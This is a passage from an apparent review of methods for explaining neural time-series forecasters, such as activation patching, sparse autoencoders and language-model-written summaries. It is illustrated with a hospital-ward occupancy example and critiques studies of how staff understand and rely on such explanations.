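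| All heads in layer 0 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| All heads in layer 1 | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| All heads in layer 2 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Best single head | 0.68 (layer 0, head 6) | 0.19 (layer 0, head 3) |

Kalnāre and colleagues conclude that layer 0, the earliest, has the most causal influence. The whole-layer results for the first pair barely support this, because copying any layer nearly corrected the error. The single-head results support it better, because no head outside layer 0 raised the probability by more than 0.18 in that pair. However, the text overstates these results by saying that five heads raised the probability above 0.78, when the rises in the accompanying chart imply that only head 6 did.

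Unlike Shapley values, these effects are not shares of the output. In the first pair, the separate effects of the eight heads in layer 0 add up to 3.40, but copying all eight together adds only 0.89, partly because a probability cannot exceed 1. For head 6, the effects of copying its output one time step at a time add up to only 0.43, while copying the whole head adds 0.68. The five strongest single-step patches together raised the probability to 0.54, but adding the sixth lowered it to 0.48.

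The most important head also differed between the two pairs, so an analyst would have to repeat the search to explain a third error. Two errors by one small classifier are weak evidence about forecasters, but the procedure can also be applied to them. An analyst would choose two weeks with different forecasts and measure the change in the predicted number of patients instead of the change in probability.

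### Sparse autoencoders

Patching a head shows where information passes, but not what the information is. A transformer's state at one position is a long list of numbers, and a single number may contribute to many patterns. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent more features than they have dimensions by letting the features overlap.

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that re-expresses such a state as a few active features. Its encoder turns the state x into a longer list z and sets nearly all of it to zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the state from what is left:

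$$z=\mathrm{TopK}\bigl(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x-b_{\mathrm{dec}})+b_{\mathrm{enc}},\,k\bigr)\qquad \hat x=W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z+b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

TopK keeps the k largest entries, and training adjusts the weights W and offsets b to bring the rebuilt state x̂ close to x. Analysts name a feature by looking at what activates it. In the speaker model, for example, one feature responded most strongly to recordings of a single speaker in which three channels peaked while a fourth dipped. Kalnāre and colleagues did not test whether this feature affected the classification.

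A feature's name is weak evidence of what the network learned. *Superposition Is Not Necessary* (Yıldırım, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Heap and colleagues in which sparse autoencoders found seemingly interpretable features in untrained transformers. Such features may describe patterns in the data instead. Analysts therefore also intervene by setting a feature to zero, decoding the altered list of feature values, putting the result back into the network and checking how the forecast changes.

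### Dissecting Chronos

Mishra (2026), in *Dissecting Chronos*, did this for Chronos-T5-Large, an earlier relative of Chronos-2 with 710 million parameters. Its encoder processes the window and its decoder produces the forecast, and each has 24 blocks. Mishra trained six autoencoders, three on encoder blocks 5, 11 and 23, two on decoder blocks 11 and 23, and one on the connection through which decoder block 11 receives the encoder's output. Each autoencoder converts a state of 1,024 numbers into 8,192 features, of which at most 64 can be active at once.

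Mishra named the features by running Chronos on artificial series with known trends, seasonal cycles, jumps in level and other properties, then matching each feature to the property it correlated with best. Only 17.2% of the 49,152 features correlated strongly enough to get a label. In encoder block 5, the most common labels were rapid oscillation and high volatility. In block 11, 1,024 features responded to upward jumps in level and only 45 to seasonality. Block 23 had features in every category, with seasonality the most common at 1,439 features.

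Mishra then removed features one at a time and measured the forecast error on electricity-transformer data, using the continuous ranked probability score. This score compares the whole predicted distribution with the actual outcome, and lower is better. The main runs used 256 windows, a horizon of 64 steps and only four sampled forecasts per window. A larger run on block 23 used 1,024 windows and eight sampled forecasts per window.

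| Encoder block | Features removed, one at a time | Median rise in error | Largest rise | Features with a label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 64 | 0.95 | 26.32 | 4.9% |
| 11 | 64 | 1.26 | 38.61 | 25.8% |
| 23 | 64 | 2.98 | 11.65 | 59.8% |
| 23, larger run | 200 | 2.37 | 2.44 | 59.8% |

All 392 removals increased the error, which Mishra takes as proof that the forecaster uses all of these features. Removing 64 features together raised the error from 2.61 to 25.32 at block 11, but lowered it from 3.62 to 2.73 at block 23. Mishra suggests that some features in the final encoder block improve forecasts for other kinds of series but worsen them for this one.

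A simpler explanation is that passing the state through the autoencoder raises the error. Every altered run goes through the autoencoder, which does not rebuild the state perfectly, while the untouched forecaster used for comparison does not go through it. If the rebuilding alone raised the error by 2.4, removing any feature would appear to raise it by about 2.4, even if the forecaster never used that feature. The larger run fits this pattern, with an average rise of 2.37 and a standard deviation of only 0.03 across 200 features. The rebuilding loss would also explain how single removals can seem harmful when removing 64 features together helps, if the joint test started from a forecast that already included that loss. The experiment lacks a control run through the autoencoder with nothing removed.

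A constant loss cannot explain the largest effects. Removing one feature in block 11 produced a rise of 38.61, compared with a median of 1.26 for the block, so some features there probably do matter a great deal. The further claim that Chronos-T5 works by detecting abrupt changes rather than recurring patterns combines two separate results. The removals suggest that block 11 is important, and the labels show that many of its features correlate with upward jumps. But the paper does not give a label for the feature with the largest effect, and fewer than ten features in the block responded to downward jumps, which is odd for a general detector of change.

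### Evidence that individual features matter little

Yıldırım reports the missing control for a different forecaster, a one-layer version of PatchTST, which is a transformer that reads each channel separately in patches. Across eight standard datasets, passing the model's states through an autoencoder with nothing removed changed the squared error by between −1% and about +3%. Autoencoders with eight times as many features hardly did better, with an average difference of 0.214%. Multiplying the ten most active features by five changed the forecasts by only about 0.03 on average, on standardised data.

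Yıldırım concludes that competitive forecasts on these datasets do not require superposition, which would help explain why simple linear models do so well on them. Yıldırım studied only one part of one small network, so the results do not contradict the large effects in Chronos-T5. They do show that the main features an autoencoder produces can have little influence on the forecast, even when most of its features are active on most datasets.

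Redundancy could also hide a component's importance: removing the component may change the forecast little because another does the same job, as with the two nearly identical sensors. *Universal Redundancies in Time Series Foundation Models* found redundant components in the middle layers of several leading pretrained forecasters, and *Exploring Representations and Interventions in Time Series Foundation Models* (2024) found blocks of layers with similar representations.

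### Transplanting a market crash

Sanyal, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *time2time*, asked whether pretrained forecasters have an internal representation of a market crash. They used 128-day windows of the NASDAQ-100 share index from three calm periods and three crashes, those of 2000, 2008 and 2020. Instead of copying a state, they copied its statistics. At layer 8, they computed the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each hidden number across the positions in the window, and gave the calm run the crash run's values:

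$$\tilde A_{\text{calm}}=\frac{A_{\text{calm}}-\mu_{\text{calm}}}{\sigma_{\text{calm}}}\odot\sigma_{\text{crash}}+\mu_{\text{crash}}$$

The rest of the network then produced a forecast from the altered states. Forecasts fell when calm windows were given crash statistics, and were steadier when crash windows were given calm statistics. The statistics of 2000 produced a steeper fall than those of 2008. The researchers report these effects for Toto, a forecaster with 103 million parameters, and for four sizes of Chronos-T5. They show the effects in plots of selected windows, without a table of effect sizes.

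For Toto, the method may transplant much more than a summary of the crash run. Toto reads 64 days as one patch, so a 128-day window has only two positions. Suppose one hidden number is 3 and 7 at those positions in the calm run, and 10 and 4 in the crash run. The calm values have mean 5 and standard deviation 2, so they standardise to −1 and +1. Rescaling them to the crash run's mean of 7 and standard deviation of 3 gives 4 and 10, which are the crash run's own values in the opposite order. With two positions, the altered run always gets the crash run's two values, so if the averages were taken over patches, the calm window contributed only their order, and a falling forecast is unsurprising. This objection does not apply to Chronos-T5, which gives each day its own position.

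Sanyal and colleagues interpret the results as evidence of an abstract concept of a crash with graded severity. A network that tracked only slope and volatility might respond in the same way. Their artificial crashes do not rule this out, because the more severe ones were both steeper and more volatile. Transplanting statistics from a volatile, falling series that is not a market crash would be a better test.

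The researchers propose the method for stress tests, such as asking what the model would forecast if its internal state resembled that of 2008. Explaining today's forecast would instead require evidence that today's state already contains the pattern and that removing it changes the forecast.

### TimeSAE: sparse features from outside

*TimeSAE* (Oublal, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) also uses a sparse autoencoder, but trains it on the input windows and does not access the forecaster's internal states. The autoencoder expresses a window as a few active concepts and rebuilds the window from them. Training penalises differences between the forecaster's outputs for the original and rebuilt windows. To test a concept, the method switches it off, decodes a new window and runs the forecaster on that window. TimeSAE is therefore closer to the removal methods than to activation patching, but its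 altered windows should look more like real ones than those made with fixed fill values.

The researchers score an explanation by removing what it marks as relevant and squaring the change in the output. For PatchTST on the ETTh1 electricity-transformer data, TimeSAE scored 2.12, the next-best method 1.90 and integrated gradients 1.00. On heart recordings and on predicting long-jump distances, the counterfactual method CounTS scored slightly higher than TimeSAE. These comparisons are fair only if every method removes a similar amount. On artificial data with known factors, TimeSAE's estimates ranked the effects of 200 changes almost correctly, with a rank correlation of 0.94.

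Oublal and colleagues define a faithful explanation as one from which the model's prediction can be recovered. This is a weaker requirement than reflecting the process behind the prediction. TimeSAE could not distinguish the ward's copying forecaster from the extrapolating one on windows where both give the same forecasts, however good its concepts were.

A separate workshop paper with the same short name, *TimeSAE*, applies sparse autoencoders to the internal states of MOMENT, a pretrained time-series model. It reports that changing single features shifts the output in predictable ways. The autoencoder reproduces 79% of the variation in those states, so here too any test of a feature should allow for the variation lost in reconstruction.

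### From components to one forecast

Most of these results describe components across many windows, but staff need an explanation for a single window. A feature that matters on average over 256 windows may be inactive in today's window. Mishra's measure also tracks forecast error rather than the forecast itself, so a feature that pushed a forecast too high would look harmful even though it explains that forecast.

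An explanation of one forecast would have to list the features active in its input window and give, for each, a tested name, how far it moved the forecast and which past days activated it. For eight weeks of daily counts, the autoencoder at a single block of Chronos-T5 can mark 64 features as active on each of the 56 days, which makes up to 3,584 entries, and most features across the model have no label. Kalnāre and colleagues come closest to explaining single decisions, but their result is a diagram that links time steps to numbered attention heads, and a ward manager could not use a label such as "head 6 of layer 0".

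Developers can use patching more modestly, to check an explanation they already plan to show. Suppose the software tells staff that the forecast is 38 because the count has risen by eight since Tuesday. A developer can run the network on a donor week with no rise, search for the activations that differ because the rise is missing, and copy them into today's run. If the forecast falls to about 30, the network's internal behaviour supports the explanation. If it stays at 38, the explanation may be wrong, or another component may carry the same information, so the developer would have to patch groups of components before rejecting the explanation. Like gradient methods, this check needs access to the network itself.

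## How explanations are shown to staff: charts, heatmaps and written summaries

A label such as "head 6 of layer 0" is useless to ward managers, and 144 separate attributions would not help them much. Developers therefore condense the attributions into a chart, a heatmap or a few sentences. Each step in condensing them can turn a faithful attribution into a misleading display.

### From attributions to a screen

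Developers first choose the forecast to explain and the value to compare it with. If the screen doesn't show the comparison, a manager who sees +12 for Wednesday and +2 for Tuesday cannot know that these figures come from comparing the week with three days at 24 patients, or that comparing it with an empty ward would give +49 and −11. A short caption stating the comparison solves this.

Explanations of alarms need particular care because SHAP values for a risk score usually start from the average risk, while staff want to know why the score crossed the alarm threshold. Suppose the average risk is 30%, the threshold is 10% and a patient scores 15%. This sets off the alarm, but the contributions add up to −15 percentage points, so a chart titled "Why this alarm?" would mostly list reasons the risk is below average.

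Next, developers group the inputs. Six-hour blocks reduce the hospital window from 144 cells to 24. As in WindowSHAP, contributions of +6 and −6 within a block cancel out, so the block looks irrelevant even if the forecaster used both. Adding absolute values keeps the block visible but loses the direction of the contributions and their total. For the ward with fill value 0, contributions of +49 and −11 would add up to 60 patients, although the forecast is 38.

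Most screens show only the largest few contributions. Suppose the forecast is 38 patients, the starting point is 24, and the contributions are +9, +8, +7 and ten of −1 each. A chart of the top three shows a rise of 24 patients when the real difference is 14, and it doesn't show that the other ten contributions lowered the forecast. Adding one bar labelled "everything else: −10" brings the total back to 14.

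Colour scales mislead staff when software rescales them to fit the values on each screen. The largest attribution then always gets the darkest shade, so an attribution of half a patient on a quiet day looks as important as one of 12 patients on a busy day. A fixed scale, measured in patients and centred on zero, avoids this.

Rescaling can also move the zero. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (Pratama and Tseng, 2026) combines SHAP and LIME scores for credit applications after rescaling both so that the smallest and largest scores become the ends of a common range. If that range is 0 to 1, the ward's scores of −11 for Tuesday, 0 for Monday and +49 for Wednesday become 0, 0.18 and 1. Monday, which the forecaster does not use, then ranks above Tuesday. Their system also passes on the signed values, but a display that used only the rescaled scores would lose them.

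Blank cells are also ambiguous. In *Interactive Visualization for Explaining Value-level Feature Attribution in Event Prediction with RNNs*, Wang, Wang and Ma (2020) built a display that summarises attention patterns in recurrent networks. They point out that a zero could mean a real reading of zero or an event the user had filtered out, so they store filtered events as missing. A heatmap of attributions should likewise distinguish missing measurements from contributions of zero, for example by showing the former in grey and the latter in white.

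The last step is to word the explanation. An attribution can support "Wednesday's count added 12 patients to the forecast", which describes the forecaster, but not "Wednesday's count caused 12 extra patients", which is a claim about the ward.

### Two messages about Thursday

A faithful message for the ward manager could read:

> The forecast for Thursday is 38 patients (40 beds). The model took Wednesday's count of 30 and added 8, the rise since Tuesday. It did not use Monday's count. If Wednesday's count had stayed at 22, the forecast would have been 22. The model has no data on planned admissions or discharges.

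An unfaithful one could read:

> The forecast for Thursday is 38 patients in 40 beds. Occupancy has climbed steadily since Monday. High numbers on Tuesday and Wednesday are raising Thursday's forecast, so delaying a few admissions today would ease the pressure on beds.

The second message is misleading, although it is shorter, sounds more like something a colleague would say, and is right that the counts climbed. Monday's count had no effect on the forecast, and a higher count on Tuesday would have lowered it. "Steadily" is also misleading, because the forecast depends on the size of the latest jump. A steady climb of 20, 25, 30 would have given 35. The advice about admissions may be sensible, but nothing in the forecaster supports it.

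With a real neural network, developers would have to look inside it for evidence before writing even the first message, because "Took 30 and added 8" describes intermediate steps. To support the sentence about a Wednesday count of 22, they would only need to run the forecaster once more.

### What each display shows about time

| Display | What it shows about time | What it can hide or suggest wrongly |
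|---|---|---|
| Bar chart | Only the labels carry time, such as "Tuesday" | Sorting by size breaks the order of the days |
| Waterfall | The same, plus the starting value and the total | The order of the bars can look like a sequence of events |
| Heatmap over time | Which channel mattered at which hour | The readings themselves, unless each cell also contains them |
| Highlighted curve | The shape of the series around the important stretch | Direction, if all the shading has one colour |
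| What-if slider | How the forecast responds to a change on a chosen day | Effects of changes that the user does not try |
| Similar past cases | Whole histories and what followed them | Whether the forecaster used the same features of the data |

A waterfall chart starts from the forecast for the all-filled window and adds the contributions one by one to reach the real forecast. Readers can see the fill value's effect, but the intermediate levels look like stages of a calculation. With fill value 0, the ward's waterfall rises to 49 and drops back to 38, although the forecaster outputs 60, not 49, when only Wednesday's count is real.

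Highlighted curves suit staff who already read trend charts, but shading the rise from Tuesday to Wednesday would not show that the two days have opposite effects on the forecast. With a slider, staff would see the forecast fall as they raised Tuesday's value and rise as they raised Wednesday's. Sliders for single readings can create impossible input windows, such as a fever that disappears for one hour, so a slider that shifts a whole night's temperatures is usually better.

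Similar past cases show staff what happened next, which attributions do not. If the ward once had counts of 20, 22 and 30, followed by 31, the manager has a reason to doubt a forecast of 38 patients. But if the software picks cases by comparing raw counts, it will show the same cases whichever forecaster is in use, so they provide evidence about the ward without explaining the model.

### What staff made of the displays

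Three studies tested such displays on professionals, but only one used a sequence model. Zhang, Brorsson and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Centered Explainable-Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, interviewed 14 control-room operators, eight from copper mining and six from paper-pulp production. At each site, a Temporal Fusion Transformer forecast the key process variable. At the pulp mill, this was Kappa, a measure of how well the pulping is going. The dashboard had four views: the forecast with sensor data, the precision of past forecasts, a matrix of sensor weights, and sensor plots with attention scores.

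Most operators did not understand the weight matrix at first glance, though it did guide them to the sensors to inspect first. Those who knew less about AI often took a high weight to mean that a sensor would cause a change in the forecast variable, so they were puzzled that Kappa was important for forecasting Kappa. A label such as "recent Kappa readings" might have prevented this. Operators at the copper site also could not make sense of inputs such as an encoded day of the month, which they never use at work.

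Some operators interpreted the precision bands as the range in which the process should stay. Most believed that the model adjusted important variables on its own to improve results, probably because their plants already have automatic controls. The second misreading is serious because an operator who thinks the software is correcting a problem may not intervene.

A companion paper by Brorsson, Zhang and colleagues (2024), *Assessing Explainability in Time Series Models*, describes the tests in more detail. The researchers covered a forecast and asked operators to predict it from the explanations. Only four of the 13 operators used the weights or attention scores. The others looked at the sensors they normally check, and in the copper test some of those sensors were missing from the dashboard. The attention scores mostly repeated the information in the weight matrix.

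Operators were used to plotting several variables in one chart, but on the dashboard they had to memorise a value and scroll to the next sensor. Adding the familiar chart would be an easy improvement. Zhang and colleagues suggest that explanations can build trust by matching the variables operators consider essential, even when the model relies on others. This suggestion is more doubtful, because such an explanation would be plausible but unfaithful. Developers could instead plot the operators' preferred sensors beside the explanation and label them as background.

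The largest of the three studies surveyed 206 clinicians through the online platform Prolific. They compared three displays of SHAP values for a model that predicts whether an intensive-care patient will soon need intubation: a bar chart over time, a heatmap with two visual encodings, and a force plot over time, which shows contributions that raise or lower the prediction. The clinicians rated the heatmap highest for clinical usefulness and fit with their work. The data covered ten variables over seven hours for each of 4,608 patients. However, the most accurate model was a random forest, which treats its inputs as separate columns without any order, so the displays showed a time sequence that the model did not take into account. The clinicians also rated only the displays, so they might have rated a heatmap of wrong SHAP values just as highly.

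Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, interviewed 12 cardiologists, two heart-failure nurses and one internist. Each person saw the same patient's risk of worsening heart failure, explained by SHAP bars, a table of three counterfactuals and a short rule based on two laboratory values. The model was again a random forest, and it used seven laboratory values from a single time point rather than a time series.

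Twelve of the 15 ranked the SHAP bars first, mainly because they could read them quickly. But several found the axis and units unclear until the interviewers explained them, and one cardiologist said, "I don't know what a SHAP value is." Six people at first read the three counterfactuals as three successive measurements of the patient. Staff who work with trends all day will probably read any table of numbers that way unless its rows have labels such as "alternative 1".

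The interviewees also asked for normal ranges and trends. One said a steep rise often matters more than a single value, and another said a risk of 83% meant little without knowing how much it had risen. These requests are reasonable, but both additions could mislead. This model never received trends as input, so a trend line inside the explanation would suggest it had used one. Normal ranges describe healthy people, whereas SHAP values typically start from an average over the model's own data, in which more than half of the cases had worsening heart failure. A laboratory value could therefore be far above normal but below that average, and a bar showing that it lowered the risk would look like an error. Software that displays a normal range should also mark the average from which the bars start.

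Eight interviewees wanted a combination of explanations. One proposed showing the SHAP bars by default and opening the counterfactuals with a click, which would keep the first screen simple without hiding the detail.

### Explanations written by language models

Language models can turn attributions into sentences. Software first computes the attributions and ranks them by absolute size. It then builds a prompt from the top few, plus the input values, the forecast, a description of each input and instructions on length and style. For the ward, the prompt might list Wednesday as 30 patients and +12, Tuesday as 22 patients and +2, a starting point of 24 and a forecast of 38. The language model then writes the text without running the forecaster. Because its training data included a lot about hospitals, it can write convincingly about weekend discharges or winter flu whether or not the forecaster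 used them.

In Pourghasem's (2025) thesis, *Generating Natural Language Explanations for Deep Time Series Classification Models*, a language model explaining results from movement-sensor data added claims based on general knowledge of such sensors, and the prompt needed extra rules to stop it. On artificial data, the texts were more faithful and complete when the prompt contained only the most influential time steps instead of all the attributions. Pourghasem also compared these texts with fixed templates, which insert numbers into sentences that a person wrote in advance. Participants preferred the language model's texts, and most found text with a chart the most helpful. With templates, however, developers can check every possible sentence before anyone uses the system.

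The broadest comparison for forecasts is *From XAI to Stories* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026), a factorial study that generated 660 explanations of weekly electricity use in one French household. It combined four forecasting models, three attribution conditions (SHAP, LIME and none), three language models and eight prompting strategies. The forecasting models were two based on decision trees (XGBoost and a random forest), a simple neural network, and SARIMAX, a classical time-series model. None was a deep sequence model, and all the explanations covered the same three weeks.

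Two language models, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1, graded each text from 1 to 5 on accuracy, relevance to lay users, relevance to experts and helpfulness. No people rated the texts. Scores depended most on which language model wrote the text, averaging 4.66 for DeepSeek-R1, 4.29 for GPT-4o and 3.90 for Llama-3-8B. DeepSeek-R1 graded some of its own texts, although averaging its grades with GPT-4's reduces the effect on the scores.

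Attributions made almost no difference to the scores. Texts written with SHAP or LIME averaged 4.28, and those written without attributions averaged 4.24. Only relevance to experts improved clearly, from 3.78 to about 3.95. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that attributions add modest value, but the accuracy scores suggest a more worrying interpretation. Their rubric defines accuracy as faithfulness to the attributions in the prompt, yet texts written without attributions scored 4.49 for accuracy. The graders evidently rewarded correct use of whatever the prompt contained. A language model can therefore write a highly rated explanation of a forecast without any information about how the forecaster made it.

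The study also reports that chain-of-thought prompts, which ask a model to reason step by step, made the texts worse. This finding is doubtful because the researchers did not use these prompts with DeepSeek-R1, the highest-scoring model, so the averages for these prompts exclude its scores. The other two language models averaged about 4.1 across all prompts, and the chain-of-thought prompt without examples scored 4.17.

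### Checking the text against the attributions

A stricter test compares each claim in the text with the numbers in the prompt. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) applies this test to decisions about credit, promotion, remedial classes and law-school admission. Five language models each explained 100 decisions per dataset using the three largest SHAP values. Another language model extracted the claims from each text without seeing the correct answers, and the researchers compared the claims with the prompt. They checked 100 extractions by hand and found 94 fully correct.

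| Language model | Correct input values | Correct directions | Correct order of importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude-sonnet-4-6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| gpt-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| mistral-large-2512 | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| ministral-14b | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |
| gpt-4o-mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |

Each text covers three inputs, so small differences in accuracy compound. If errors were independent, about 96% of texts from the best model would have all three directions right, but only 36% of those from the worst.

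In 86% of the cases where the text got the direction of an input's effect wrong, it presented an input that had favoured the person as a reason for the unfavourable decision. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such statements plausible falsehoods. For example, one to five years of work experience always counted in an employee's favour, but gpt-4o-mini presented it as counting against the employee in 37 of 39 cases, on the grounds that longer experience goes with stability. Readers are unlikely to notice such an error because the false version is what they would expect.

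Other errors arose when the prompt contained no reason for the decision. In a third of the student cases, the three features with the largest SHAP values all lowered the predicted risk of failing. The likely cause is the mismatch described earlier between the average risk and the software's threshold, which flagged any student with a predicted risk above 10%. Two of the language models then described strengths as weaknesses, telling students who had never failed a class that they had struggled in the past. A better language model would make fewer false statements, but it still could not explain the decision from those three values.

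Instructions in the prompt do not reliably prevent reversals. Pratama and Tseng gave a small language model the predicted risk, the applicant's profile, the four most important inputs with their signs, and lists of the most important inputs across all applicants and the most sensitive inputs. They told it to name at least three inputs and describe how these changed the risk. In the credit case they audited, it reversed three of the four signs. They suspect unstable attributions, partly because income raised the predicted risk for about half of the applicants and lowered it for the rest. But that split is expected when some applicants earn much more than others, and it does not explain why a model would reverse signs stated in the prompt. One case from a small model is also weak evidence of how often this happens. Still, their recommendation to check every text after generation is sound.

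A language model can use such checks to correct the explanations it writes. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, He and Martens (2026) extract the rank, sign and value of each input from a text, compare them with the SHAP table using simple rules, and ask the language model to fix any mismatch. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, three rounds reduced the number of unfaithful texts by 90%.

Both research groups' checks skip any value the text does not state, so a vaguer text has fewer chances to fail. He and Martens's checker records each sign as +1 or −1 and has no entry for an input that had no effect, such as the ward's Monday count. The clinical texts in *NEURON* (2026) covered 94% of the total weight of the SHAP values, but a text can get a high coverage score by mentioning every important input and still get the directions wrong.

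### When the text matches but the explanation is wrong

He and Martens state that their measure assumes the attribution is fully faithful to the model. Without that assumption, a perfect score shows only that the language model copied its source correctly. An attribution's faithfulness can vary with the data. In *NVExplain*'s removal test, TimeSHAP's attributions passed on 99.1% of future steps for electricity-transformer data but on only 44.4% for influenza data. A written summary could therefore reproduce every influenza attribution correctly even though the attributions failed the test on most future steps.

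The ward example shows how the two kinds of fidelity can conflict. With a fill value of 24, Tuesday's attribution is +2. A text check would accept the sentence "Tuesday's count raised the forecast by two patients" because it matches the attribution, but most readers would conclude that a busier Tuesday means a higher forecast. The sentence "A busier Tuesday would have lowered the forecast" is true of the forecaster, but a check that compares only signs would probably reject it.

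Developers can avoid this conflict by testing such sentences on the forecaster. Raising Tuesday's count from 22 to 23 and rerunning the forecaster gives 30 + 7 = 37, one patient fewer than before, which confirms the second sentence for a change of that size. Software could run these tests automatically if the language model had to write each claim as a specific change to the window and its effect on the forecast. Claims that do not fit this form, such as "the ward is under seasonal pressure", would need other evidence or have to be removed.

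## What explanations do to staff's understanding and decisions

A ward manager may misread, ignore or place too much trust in a written summary, even one that matches its attributions perfectly. Researchers study these effects by showing people a model's output with and without an explanation and comparing what they do. Few of these experiments used a sequence model, and most used cases with no time order, such as a house or a photograph, so their results apply only partly to forecasts.

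### Four outcomes

Experiments measure four different outcomes, and papers often treat one as evidence of another.

| Outcome | How a researcher could measure it on the ward |
|---|---|
| Felt understanding | Ask the manager to rate "I understand how the model works" from 1 to 5 |
| Ability to predict the model | Ask whether the forecast would rise or fall if Tuesday's count had been 23 |
| Trust | Ask how confident the manager is in the forecast, or record how often they use it |
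| Quality of decisions | Compare the number of beds they staff with the number patients needed |

A manager who reads "Occupancy has climbed steadily since Monday" may trust the forecast of 38 patients and feel that they understand it, yet wrongly predict that a busier Tuesday would have raised it. If 38 patients do arrive, the manager will still have staffed the right number of beds.

### Appropriate reliance

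More trust is an improvement only if the forecasts are accurate. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) defines appropriate reliance as accepting accurate AI advice and rejecting incorrect advice. To measure it, researchers need both good and bad forecasts with known outcomes, so that they can count how many good ones people follow and how many bad ones they reject.

Suppose 80 of 100 forecasts are good, and staff without explanations follow 60% of both the good and the bad ones. They follow 48 good forecasts and reject 8 bad ones, making 56 right choices. If explanations persuade them to follow 80% of both kinds, they make 64 + 4 = 68 right choices. Their decisions have improved, but they are no better at telling good forecasts from bad. If only 20 of the 100 forecasts were good, the same increase in trust would reduce the right choices from 44 to 32.

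When the advice is a number, researchers can ask for an estimate before and after people see it. The weight of advice is the share of the distance to the advice that a person moves:

$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{\text{final estimate}-\text{first estimate}}{\text{advice}-\text{first estimate}}$$

A manager who expects 32 patients, sees a forecast of 38 and settles on 35 gives the forecast a weight of 0.5. If 37 patients arrive, moving to 35 cuts the error from five to two. If 31 arrive, it increases the error from one to four. The weight is the same in both cases because it measures how far the forecast moved the manager's estimate, not whether the estimate improved.

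### Predicting how the forecaster responds

Ma and colleagues ran one of the few experiments with a sequence model. They recruited 160 people online, half of them with a computer science background, and showed explanations to half of each group. Everyone saw a chart of 12 months of data and an LSTM's forecast for the next month. They answered eight questions, such as whether the forecast would go up, go down or remain stable if sales in December 2016 had been higher.

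Among people without a computer science background, those with explanations scored significantly higher (p = .021). Explanations made no detectable difference among the others (p = .958). The published test statistics imply that a randomly chosen person with explanations would outscore one without them about 65% of the time in the first subgroup and about 50% of the time, the same as chance, in the second, counting ties as half.

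Ma and colleagues conclude that the explanations were more effective for people without a computing background. But a significant result in one subgroup and not in the other does not show that the subgroups differ, and the paper does not report a test of the difference. A rough calculation from its statistics gives a p-value of about 0.1 for the difference, which could easily be due to chance.

Besides the chart, people in the explanation group received a written rule for reading it after a wrong answer: if a past value has a positive contribution, increasing it raises the forecast. The control group did not receive this rule, so the gain may have come partly or wholly from learning it.

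The rule can also mislead people reading Shapley values. Someone who applied it to the ward's value of +2 for Tuesday would wrongly expect a busier Tuesday to raise the forecast.

An explanation can also make people less accurate than they would be without one. In *XForecast* (2024), which tests text explanations of time-series forecasts, people drew forecasts for 20 series, first without an explanation and then with one. Texts rated useful on two automatic metrics improved accuracy by 5%, while the other texts reduced it by 11%. If these averages held elsewhere, showing every text would improve accuracy overall only if more than two thirds of them were rated useful. However, the sample was small, and the study included only texts on which the two metrics agreed.

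People can learn to recognise a simple model's forecasts from examples. Eini Porat, Gutman and colleagues (2026), in *INSIGHTS*, showed 103 participants six forecasts of share prices and then asked them to pick out the same model's forecast from three options. Participants who saw examples chosen by the researchers' method were right 77% of the time, compared with 68% for those who saw examples chosen by an older method (p = .08). Guessing would give 33%. The time-series model only repeated the previous price with some noise, which is much easier to recognise than a deep network's behaviour.

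### Ratings of understanding and trust

Truss and colleagues tested whether a language model could make explanation charts easier to understand. They showed 128 people seven charts, including SHAP and LIME plots, with and without text written by GPT-5.6 Sol. On five-point scales, the text raised average perceived understanding from 3.61 to 3.96 and perceived trust from 3.76 to 4.01. None of the charts explained a sequence model's forecast. Five were about tabular data, one was about a written biography and one was about an image.

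The researchers did not test whether people could predict the models' behavior or made better decisions. Trust may have risen because people read about accuracy improvements, whether or not they understood the charts better. The researchers had prompted the language model to present the chart as decision support and to include any relevant accuracy improvements. For a heatmap of a circuit board, the text therefore included the finding that such heatmaps had raised inspectors' balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on faulty and on faultless boards, from 88.6% to 96.3%. This chart also had the largest gain in perceived understanding, 0.53 points.

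Truss and colleagues report that perceived understanding statistically accounted for almost all of the gain in trust. They acknowledge that this does not show that understanding caused the gain, because they measured understanding without varying it independently. People who liked the text could have rated both their understanding and their trust higher.

Wording also affects whether clinicians accept advice. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) compared three versions of a decision-support system's output: the result alone, the result with SHAP values, and a version that added an explanation in clinical terms. Clinicians accepted the advice most with the clinical explanation, and acceptance correlated with trust, satisfaction and perceived usability. The study did not test forecasts from a sequence model. Higher acceptance helps patients only when the advice is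 right, and an explanation in familiar terms may persuade clinicians because it is plausible. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024), people likewise reported better comprehension and more trust with occlusion explanations than with SHAP, largely because they preferred text.

Regular use of explanations does not show that staff understand them either. In *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling*, a 2026 study of a scheduling system rather than a sequence forecaster, 82 of 156 nurses regularly viewed the SHAP explanations, and those who viewed them more tended to be more satisfied. The researchers did not test whether the nurses interpreted the explanations correctly.

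### Advice on doses and house prices

Ratings can also be unrelated to behaviour. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, asked 86 intensive-care doctors to prescribe fluid and a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. Each doctor saw 16 cases. Some cases came with no advice, and others with doses from other doctors, doses from an AI system, or the AI's doses plus a simple display of feature importance. The researchers compared the doses with those that doctors prescribed for the same patients without advice:

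| Information shown | Average change in fluid (ml/h) | Average change in vasopressor (mcg/kg/min) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI's doses | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI's doses with feature importance | 85 | 0.05 |

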